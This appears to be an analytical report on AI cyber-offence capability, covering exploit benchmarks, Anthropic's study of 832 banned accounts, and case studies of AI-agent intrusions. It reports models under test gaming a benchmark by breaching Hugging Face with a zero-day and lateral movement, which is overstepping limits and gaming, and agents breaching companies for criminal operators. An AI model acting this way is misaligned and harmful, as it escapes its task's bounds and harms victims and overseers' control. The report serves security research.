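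The most direct evidence about operator skill is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Unlike typical novices, these engineers could program, had an unrestricted model, and could ask some of the world's best vulnerability researchers for advice. There is also no record of how often such requests failed. The anecdote is still believable because the specialists' own prompts contained little specialist knowledge.

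Anthropic had already counted "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities by April. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its May report on a programme giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, gave more precise figures. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical in severity. About 50 partner organisations had separately found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software.

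Developers fixed few of these flaws at first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the programme began. The ledger listed 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Of the flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, whose company sells vulnerability data, doubts Anthropic's claim that about nine in ten findings are real, because withdrawn findings outnumber fixed ones.

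That comparison is unfair to Anthropic. Withdrawing a mistaken report can take minutes, while fixing a real flaw may take weeks of a volunteer's time, so withdrawals will look too common early in the process. The 245 withdrawals are about 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, which is roughly what one would expect if nine in ten were real. Garrity's point about severity is stronger. The maintainers know how people use their software, and they evidently thought many of the flaws were less serious than the model's ratings implied. Maintainers have some reason to play down flaws in their own work, but the independent firms also lowered many of the ratings.

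Checking these reports took far more skilled labour than finding the flaws. An attacker can skip most of that checking, because they need only one flaw that works and have no maintainers to satisfy. For memory errors, a standard tool can confirm automatically that the program misbehaved. No such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that a stranger can get past, so someone has to judge whether the behaviour is a mistake. A novice could therefore probably rely on the model for memory errors sooner than for logic flaws. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that people testing these models in real environments thought the models might still need significant human expertise to work well.

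In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) disputes that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Axios reported in June, in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level, which supports his first point. The evidence that Mythos is unusually good at exploiting flaws is much better, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym tested several companies' models on the same tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploitation, and explains that people missed it partly because models were already scoring near the maximum on older benchmarks.

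OpenAI soon reported finding zero-days too. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox. Google has fixed the problem. The researchers also found serious vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system and a widely used database. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

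### How far the scores apply to hardened, current software

Turning on ordinary defences makes most of the benchmark attacks fail. After the main ExploitGym test, Wang and colleagues repeated the tasks that each agent had solved, with standard protections enabled. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. GPT-5.4 had turned a flaw that merely crashed a testing version of V8 into a complete attack, but that attack also failed with the defences on. These results suggest that the headline score mostly measures skill at an easier version of the job. They also suggest that the defences give less protection each year, since the weaker models lost all or nearly all of their successes, while the strongest kept more than a quarter.

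Anthropic's best-known demonstration has a similar weakness. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox 147, compared with two for Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts. Flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, "without the browser's process sandbox" and some other protections, and that Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws. Many of the successes also came from a few easy flaws. With the two easiest left out, Mythos Preview took full control in only 4.4% of attempts, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results. These are good reasons to distrust 181 as a measure of danger to Firefox users. The model itself is harder to dismiss, because it exploited 18 flaws on ExploitBench with V8's normal defences running.

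Cheng and colleagues compare complete success on ExploitBench to taking control of a browser tab. To take over the whole computer, an attacker would still need another vulnerability to escape the browser's outer sandbox, and perhaps one more to gain administrator privileges.

Old vulnerabilities may also be easier for a model because it may have read analyses of them, or even exploits, during training. Because of this concern, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new set, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Familiarity may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could be harder and V8's defences keep improving. Still, Astra's 39.0% is a much better guide than its 100% to what it can do against a current browser.

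That is still a high figure for work that few people in the world could do. During the new test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks. OpenAI reports that in separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and combined several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to gain administrator access. These tests are the closest to a real attack on up-to-date software. They show that such attacks are possible, but OpenAI ran them itself and has not published how many attempts they took or how much the experts contributed, so they provide little evidence of how reliably a less skilled person could produce one.

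Benchmarks also make the work easier by giving the agent the exact software version and usually the source code. ExploitGym lets the agent reset the target after a failed attempt, whereas a real server that keeps crashing may alert its owner, and the attacker may get only one try. Missing source code seems to be the smallest of these obstacles. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct source code from compiled programs and then find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a benchmark of this kind of reconstruction, with one attempt per task.

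The benchmarks are much more realistic for known vulnerabilities, because many organisations run software that lacks the latest fixes. An attacker can take their time studying a fix and test an exploit on their own copy of the program. Axios reported that Mythos Preview turned 18 Firefox fixes into eight working exploits. It also wrote eight exploits for a set of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. These exploits would be useful only against machines that haven't been fully updated.

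### Zero-days in real intrusions

The clearest case of AI models using a zero-day in a real intrusion occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on the ExploitGym benchmark with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models tried to get the solutions from a Hugging Face database instead of solving the tasks as intended. OpenAI says they found and combined vulnerabilities, including a zero-day, to reach it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents got into Hugging Face through flaws in how it processed data, raised their privileges and moved laterally through its internal systems. They took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

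The models also used exposed credentials, so one intrusion combined a zero-day exploit, the hardest way into a system, with one of the easiest. A skilled human intruder would also have used an exploit only where there was no easier way in. An investigator who saw only one of these methods might have suspected a well-funded team or an amateur, depending on which it was.

No skilled operator directed the attack, but the models had other advantages that most criminals lack. One model was unavailable outside OpenAI, and OpenAI says the models used substantial computing power on the first stage alone. The incident shows that agents can carry out such an intrusion without expert guidance, but it provides much less evidence about what an ordinary person could do with a model they can buy.

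This case is unusually well documented because the developer, OpenAI, had records of what its models did. The victim, Hugging Face, could establish much less. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to Willison, a programmer who compared the published accounts. By then Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, Axios reports. It could tell that an autonomous agent had broken in, but not which model was behind it.

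Evidence that criminals or states have used AI-found zero-days is much weaker, and the Hugging Face case helps explain why. Investigators may recover an attacker's exploit, but it rarely shows whether a person or a model found the flaw. Oddly polished comments or a machine-like style can suggest that AI wrote the exploit, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. A model could also have found the flaw before a person rewrote the code by hand. Proof would normally require the attacker's files or the AI company's logs, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no company logs.

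The Cairn campaign is a borderline case because some of its agents exploited unpublished flaws in the shops' own code. But each of those flaws gave access to only one shop, whereas a zero-day in a common browser or server program could give access to millions of systems.

Criminals may also have little need for zero-days. Axios points out that most attacks use known vulnerabilities that organisations have not yet fixed. A zero-day also loses much of its value once a defender notices it and the software maker issues a fix. For a criminal who will accept any victim, it makes more sense to have an agent write exploits from published fixes. A zero-day is worth far more to a state that wants to get into one well-defended network and stay there unnoticed, and that state has good reason to keep secret how it found the flaw.

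## How skilled the people behind recorded attacks were

Attackers' files and AI companies' logs can show how much the operator knew, and could also show whether a person or a model found a flaw.

### The 832 accounts Anthropic banned

The largest published collection of this kind comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. They summarised what each user had done and matched the attack techniques to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's standard catalogue of attacker behaviour. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques and narrower sub-techniques, which covered all 14 tactics in the edition then current.

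The median account used AI for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago such a range might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation. But most of the activity was preparation. While 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware, only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Lateral movement is only possible once an attacker is inside a network, so the lower figure may partly reflect how many of these people failed to get in or had not yet tried.

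Skill made little difference to the number of techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives an average of about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. Beginners with AI evidently attempt most of the same kinds of things as experts. The count doesn't measure how well they do them, because a clumsy attempt counts the same as a successful one.

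These accounts are not a representative sample of attackers. They all used one company's models, the company caught them all, and Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to map. An expert who asks Claude for help with one obscure step may never attract attention, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer cannot appear in the sample. The study therefore probably misses many of the most careful operators. It may also miss the least skilled beginners, whose activity left too little detail to map.

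Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, collected prompt histories that attackers had left behind while using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that these attackers had all levels of skill, so the variety is not limited to Anthropic's users. But the Talos collection is also biased, because it includes only people who accidentally exposed their records.

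### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three components.

| Component | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the user, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm, and access through tools that can automate actions |
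| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation |

Despite its name, the vulnerability component has nothing to do with software flaws. It measures how much the AI could contribute.

Guru and colleagues add the components of their risk formula because they wanted to find the accounts that most deserved a defender's attention, including accounts where one component was absent or unclear. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will not succeed.

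Suppose a user tells Claude that he wants to rob a company and gets working malware, but investigators find no sign that he has used it. They give him 28 points for threat, 28 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Another user makes a crude attack on a small online shop and gets 14, 14 and 12. Adding the components gives the first user 56 points and the second 40. Multiplying them, after converting each to a fraction of its maximum, gives the first user 0.8 × 0.8 × 0, or zero, and the second 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. An analyst who started with the highest multiplied scores would therefore reach the user with working malware last.

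Adding makes sense for a company that wants to stop such a man before he finds a victim. But with this method, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, a high score does not mean an attack is likely to succeed. Two accounts with 56 points may also have little in common, since one could belong to a skilled criminal who got modest help and the other to a beginner who got a lot.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to a shift toward work inside compromised networks. The use of AI to list the accounts on a victim's system rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. They say that more users of low and middling skill were asking for help with live operations. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

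The scoring method offers another possible explanation. The vulnerability component depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic released more capable models during the year. A user who made the same request in March 2026 as in March 2025 could have received a higher score only because Claude had become better at fulfilling it. That would be a real increase in danger, but not evidence that the operators had changed.

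### What a correlation of 0.28 means

The threat component includes the user's technical sophistication. Claude graded this from the prompts and tools in each account, considering the expertise required, the operator's skill, whether the tools were custom-made and how advanced the work was. Guru and colleagues then removed this grade from the score and checked whether it predicted the rest. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

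With a correlation of 0.28, differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Skilled users tended to score somewhat higher, but there must have been many exceptions. Guru and colleagues conclude that an attacker's skill only weakly predicts how much AI helps them.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not mean that beginners now do as much harm as experts. The rest of the score partly measures the model's contribution, so an expert who needs little help could score low there and still do enormous damage.

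The skill grade is also doubtful. If Claude writes a custom tool for a beginner, a grader that looks for custom tools may credit the beginner with it. Such mistakes could make the link between skill and risk look stronger than it is, while random grading errors would make it look weaker. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger, because the company designed the score, its model graded the skill, and the data on individual accounts are anonymous.

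Guru and colleagues report that leaving out technical sophistication hardly changed the ranking of the accounts, and that the top six stayed in the same order. This mainly shows that the company chose to give the sophistication grade little weight in the total, though it is also reassuring about the arithmetic.

The score gives more points to users of programmable tools such as Claude Code than to users of the ordinary chat window, yet the two groups had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Chat users must therefore have earned more points on other factors. Perhaps Anthropic notices them only when their requests are unusually bad, which would be another sign of how strongly selection shapes these results.

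Asking for help with lateral movement was the clearest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 users who did so scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the most heavily weighted activities. It still makes sense as a warning sign, because a person who needs help moving through a network has usually got into one. Asking for malware is weaker evidence, since the person may never use it.

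### The espionage campaign of November 2025

One operation received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found and stopped a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

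The operators had connected Claude Code to open-source security-testing programs so that it could run them itself instead of recommending commands to a person. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude mapped the targets' systems, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It adapted when it encountered unexpected systems, and it prepared tens of thousands of records for removal. People set the strategy and directed the final download.

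The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a comparable range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues therefore argue that the number of techniques cannot explain why this group was so dangerous. They attribute the danger to orchestration, meaning that the harness let Claude link the stages of the attack and decide on its own what to do next.

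A list of techniques shows little of such linking. Someone who asks a chatbot for a scanning program on Monday and a data-sorting program on Thursday has used AI for two techniques, but still has to run both programs, understand the results and work out the steps in between. An agent in a suitable harness can do all of that within hours. ATT&CK would record the same techniques in both cases, and when Guru and colleagues wrote, it had no entry for an AI that runs the whole sequence.

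The description of what Claude did supports this argument better than the score of 100, which cannot isolate the effect of orchestration. The maximum marks for the three components add up to 100, so the group must have received full marks for threat, which includes technical sophistication, and for impact. It had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. A skilled state-sponsored group with victims like these would have scored very high on both components even if its staff had typed every command by hand.

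*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers also had doubts about the campaign and questioned the claim that coding agents had made unprecedented automated attacks possible. The campaigns of 2026, some of which people outside Anthropic investigated, have made that claim much easier to believe. The 80 to 90% figure is still Anthropic's own estimate, and it describes a share of the work rather than the skill, so the remaining 10 to 20% could easily include the hardest decisions.

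### Whether a harness takes skill to build

GTG-1002 built its own harness, which suggests that skill still mattered in the campaign. Someone had to choose the tools, connect them to the model, divide the operation into tasks the model could finish and decide when a person should step in. On this view, AI has moved the skilled work from carrying out the intrusion to designing the system that carries it out.

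Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that fits this view well. AI agents handled much of the group's work, from sending phishing emails to organising stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents changed and rebuilt it. The person in charge stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Few beginners could have designed such a system or known what to refine.

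But others can reuse a harness once someone has built it. Anthropic says in the September report that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free programs anyone can download now reproduce much of the same harness. Experts have long packaged their knowledge for novices in this way, as Lipson described in 2002. Unlike the toolkits he described, which contained particular attacks, a harness contains a general method for getting a model to find attacks itself.

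Guru and colleagues go further and warn of a future in which unskilled attackers can "build, command, and operate expert-level harnesses". There is much better evidence that such attackers can operate these harnesses than that they can build them. The September report does describe a Chinese-speaking operation whose agents researched vulnerabilities around the clock, with a lead agent dividing the work among others. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, undergraduates ran at least part of it, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Students who can set up a system like this are more skilled than novices, even if they lack a veteran's experience.

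How much attackers automate can be only loosely related to their skill. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes what the security company TrendAI found on servers left exposed by three attackers targeting Japan. One attacker used a free program that divided the work among 44 agents, which probed at least 19 organisations and wrote a report on each in the same format. Another led the attack personally and used AI to speed up planning and tool-building. The third, the one TrendAI called "experienced", used AI only to help write tools and scripts.

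The three cases suggest that heavy use of orchestration is now poor evidence of expertise. It was better evidence in 2025, when a group had to build the harness itself. But three cases cannot establish a trend, and an experienced operator may have formed working habits before good agents existed.

Setting up the model can still be an obstacle. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says open models of similar ability are cheaper but "potentially more difficult to set up" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). A novice who needs an open-weight model may therefore have to wait until someone else makes setup easy. People have packaged harnesses quickly, so that wait will probably be short.

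### The novice who breached 14 companies

The best-documented beginner carelessly left his AI agents on somebody else's server. The security research group OALABS reports in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* that the server's owner discovered the intruder, downloaded his working directory and handed it over. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and Codex, and records of breaches of at least 14 companies. The sessions included everything the man had typed, which tools the agents had used and the models' reasoning.

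These records show what the operator did and what the AI did. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he mostly gave vague orders such as "recon this" and let Claude work out the rest. Claude researched the exposed services, found possible vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, checked that it had access and collected the data. After each success, it wrote a report on how it had got in and what the data might be worth. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* adds that his prompts were full of typos and grammatical errors.

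The attacker's vague requests suggest that he lacked technical knowledge, because he kept relying on Claude to decide what to look for. His bad spelling is weak evidence of this, especially since he may not have been writing in his first language. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical execution that he seemed to lack.

He did know that an intruder starts with reconnaissance, and he regularly stole other people's Claude installations and worked from servers that weren't his. One installation had belonged to a software developer whose machine was compromised in early February 2026. Two weeks later the whole server was copied to a machine the attacker controlled. Claude had also taken part in that break-in, so it is hard to say how much of even this he did himself. "Novice" seems a fair description of his technical ability, but he had probably picked up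 some idea of how intruders operate.

OALABS identified the models his agents used as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which it described as at least one generation behind the leading models. This case is evidence against the idea that only the newest systems can make up for a lack of skill.

The AI did not make him good at crime in general. He asked Claude to edit a CV that gave his full name, education and location, and he later revealed his home internet address while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines. OALABS believes he was a young man in Addis Ababa. He also asked how to profit from the data, and BGR reports that he tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. The logs contain no confirmation that he made any money.

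OALABS could study this attacker only because he left his records on a machine whose owner was paying attention, so his case doesn't show that beginners always give themselves away. A beginner who made the same requests from his own rented server, and wrote his CV without help, might have breached 14 companies without anyone learning how.

### The campaign against more than 100 websites

The Cairn campaign, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker attacked online shops, seems at first to be an even clearer case of AI replacing skill. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report, says the hacker's instructions outlined the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents then worked alone, and a successful break-in typically took them about 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland of NorForge estimated that the AI usage cost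 around $5,000 in total, excluding the operator's time and the servers.

The operator did not have to build the harness, because Cairn is free. Snorre explains that Cairn treats each attack as a project with a starting point and a goal. The agents post their discoveries on a shared board and choose what to try next until they reach the goal or run out of ideas. A person can post hints on the same board, so an expert could help by pointing out a promising discovery that the agents had ignored.

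The agents often managed without expert oversight. When they found no weakness in one big company's main web application, they searched digital records for connected systems and found a control panel open to the internet. They discovered a subtle flaw in how the panel processed data and reported that, after hours of trial and error, they had used the flaw to run commands on the server. Snorre, who has worked in cyber security for nearly three decades, told Reuters, "It's not script kiddie stuff," using a term for unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools.

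The operator's knowledge is much less clear. Short instructions do not prove ignorance, since an expert with a capable agent has no reason to write long ones. Anthropic's specialists used short prompts when they had Mythos Preview search for zero-days. The campaign also needed more organisation than the novice's did. Snorre found 14 control panels that probably belonged to the same operation. He also found tasks that seemed to come from an automated system, which had already checked that each site was a working shop. Someone who can build that, or get an AI to build it, understands how to run a large operation, although this operator also left the panels open to anyone who found them.

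The attacks may also have involved more than one person. Reuters describes a single hacker, but Snorre describes a cluster of activity and calls the people behind it a group. He linked the panels by their language, instructions and targets, which several people working together could share. The case is good evidence that each break-in took little human effort, but it is weaker evidence of what one person can do.

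Some of the intrusions were easier than the victims' famous names suggest. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, told Reuters that the attack hit a standalone site with only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site that an outside supplier ran for it. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Companies have an interest in playing down a breach, but it is quite plausible that the agents got into neglected, peripheral websites and never reached the companies' main networks.

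Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open Cairn panels, and he assumes that state-sponsored attackers know how to secure theirs. Anthropic's September report has a different bias, because the company chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical. The public record therefore overrepresents careless and remarkable operators, so nobody can use it to work out what share of attackers are beginners.

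The September report gives some idea of what AI adds for experienced attackers. It covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another breach, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

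Not all of these people were careful. One French-speaking operator exposed his own servers and passwords, much as the novice had exposed his identity. But he also ran a shop for stolen payment cards, and other affiliates put stolen data on a public website to press a victim to pay. They already had ways to make money from break-ins before an agent sped up the work, while the man in Addis Ababa was still asking Claude what his data might be worth.

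## Tests graded by the human skill a task requires

Records of real attacks rarely show how much skill each step would have taken without AI. Evaluators can measure this more directly by judging how hard a task is for people and then giving it to a model to do alone. If the model succeeds, an operator with the same model and harness would not need to know how to do that task.

### How evaluators grade a task

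The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI uses 70 of the 96 tasks in the full suite to compare new models with older ones, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number of those 70 tasks at each level.

| Level | Tasks | Who could typically solve them |
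|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | Someone with a technical background, such as a data analyst, but little experience of cyber security |
| Apprentice | 25 | Someone with roughly 1–3 years of cyber security experience |
| Practitioner | 19 | Someone with 3–10 years of experience |
| Expert | 8 | Someone with 10 years of experience or more |

Someone with no technical background would fall below the lowest level. The boundaries between levels are also rough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes apprentice-level work as needing less than one year of experience. An average over all 70 tasks can also be misleading, because so few are at expert level. A model that solved everything except the expert tasks would score 89%.

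The testing company Irregular instead grades tasks as easy, medium or hard. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* says hard tasks require advanced or expert security research skills, but doesn't translate this into years of experience. A hard task might involve combining several vulnerabilities, working out how an undocumented protocol operates, or finding the weakness in an unfamiliar piece of cryptography. Unlike AISI's ratings, which describe who could do a task, Irregular's describe what the task demands. Both sets of ratings rely on specialists' judgement, and neither organisation publishes most of its tasks, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings.

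Cybench, a public benchmark of tasks from hacking competitions, offers a measure that depends less on judgement. The competitions recorded how long the first successful team took to solve each task. A task that took the fastest team an hour might take a competent professional most of a day. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used these first-solve times as his main guide when estimating how long other capture-the-flag tasks would take. He later agreed with a reader that relying on them made his figures hard to compare with ordinary completion times.

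### Results by level since 2023

The best models solved fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later, according to the *Trends Report*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Irregular saw a similar change in its own tests. Scores on its easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months, but scores on the hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then reached about 60% by late autumn. The harnesses also improved during that time, so the gains did not come from the models alone.

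Steady progress on the individual steps of a task can produce a jump like this. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task has five steps and a model must get every one right. If its chance of success at each step is 60%, it will complete the task about 8% of the time. If that chance rises to 90%, it will complete the task about 59% of the time.

The best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. This is weaker evidence, because the tasks are public and their solutions may have been in the models' training data. Irregular keeps its own tasks private to reduce that risk, and it still found a large improvement.

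Mythos Preview did better on AISI's lower-level tasks than on its expert tasks. The technology news site The Decoder reports scores of roughly 95% on technical non-expert tasks and 85% on apprentice tasks. The model could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt on these lower-level tasks, compared with 50 million on the expert tasks. With equal budgets, the difference between the lower-level and expert scores would probably have been larger.

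AISI's post about GPT-5.5 gives Mythos Preview a score of 68.6% on expert tasks, 4.4 percentage points lower than in AISI's first post. The reason is unclear, but chance could easily account for the difference. AISI made five attempts at each task. If there were only eight expert tasks, as in the 70-task subset, that would be 40 attempts, and two more failures would lower the score by five points. A different selection of tasks could also have lowered the score. AISI received a newer version of the model after its first post, but that version did better in other tests, so it is unlikely to be the reason. By either score, the model solved about seven in ten of the tasks that AISI considers expert work.

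Some recent models are less capable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Irregular's tests of Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model. Beam's average success rate on single tasks ranged from 43% to 60% across categories, but it completed none of the longer scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks. A success rate of around 50% is more useful to someone who already has some expertise, because they can choose suitable tasks for the model and notice when it has failed, both of which a novice would find much harder.

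### How a time horizon works

A level covers a wide range of difficulty, since some practitioner tasks are for people with three years of experience and others for people with nine. A finer measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The research non-profit METR developed the method for software tasks, and several groups have since applied it to cyber security.

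Evaluators first measure or estimate how long each task takes a human. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The evaluators then run a model on all the tasks and compare its successes and failures with the logarithm of the human times. The logarithm makes every doubling an equal step, so going from 10 minutes to 20 is the same increase as going from 10 hours to 20.

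Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Evaluators describe the decline with an S-shaped curve, which in its common form is:

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^k

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the odds of success. Evaluators choose the values of H and k that best fit the model's results, then find the task length at which the fitted curve gives a 50% or 80% chance of success.

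For a hypothetical model with an H of 60 minutes and a k of 1, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success.

| Human expert time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If k were 2, success would fall more steeply around the one-hour mark, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons can therefore differ from one model to another.

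The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person. The model may finish in a few minutes or take much longer, and it may fail at some shorter tasks. AISI says Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each.

Which horizon matters more depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. A 50% chance of success is plenty for someone who can keep trying on their own copy of a program, but even 80% may not be enough for someone who gets only one try.

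### How fast the horizons have grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. After two years, a 15-minute horizon would reach two hours at the slower rate and more than eight and a half hours at the faster one.

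The two estimates cover different periods, so the difference between them does not mean that progress sped up this much in three months. The *Trends Report* puts the horizon at under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025, and it calls 8 months an upper bound on the doubling time. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so it leaves out the slower early years. AISI thinks progress accelerated, and it probably did, but the acceleration began well before November 2025.

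Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also found a faster rate when it measured from a later start date. It tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

The February estimate is fairly stable. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Software engineering is a related skill, so the similar rate makes it less likely that AISI's trend is specific to its own tasks.

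In June 2025, Peters found a doubling time of about five months, using five benchmarks. But the best models in his study had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, as he recalls in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, while AISI put the horizon at over an hour around the same time. Differences in the tasks and the number of attempts may explain some of this gap, and the competition times probably explain some too. If the fastest team takes a tenth as long as a typical expert on every task, using its times makes every model's horizon ten times shorter but leaves the doubling time unchanged, because all the horizons shrink by the same factor. Estimates of growth are therefore easier to compare between studies than the horizons themselves.

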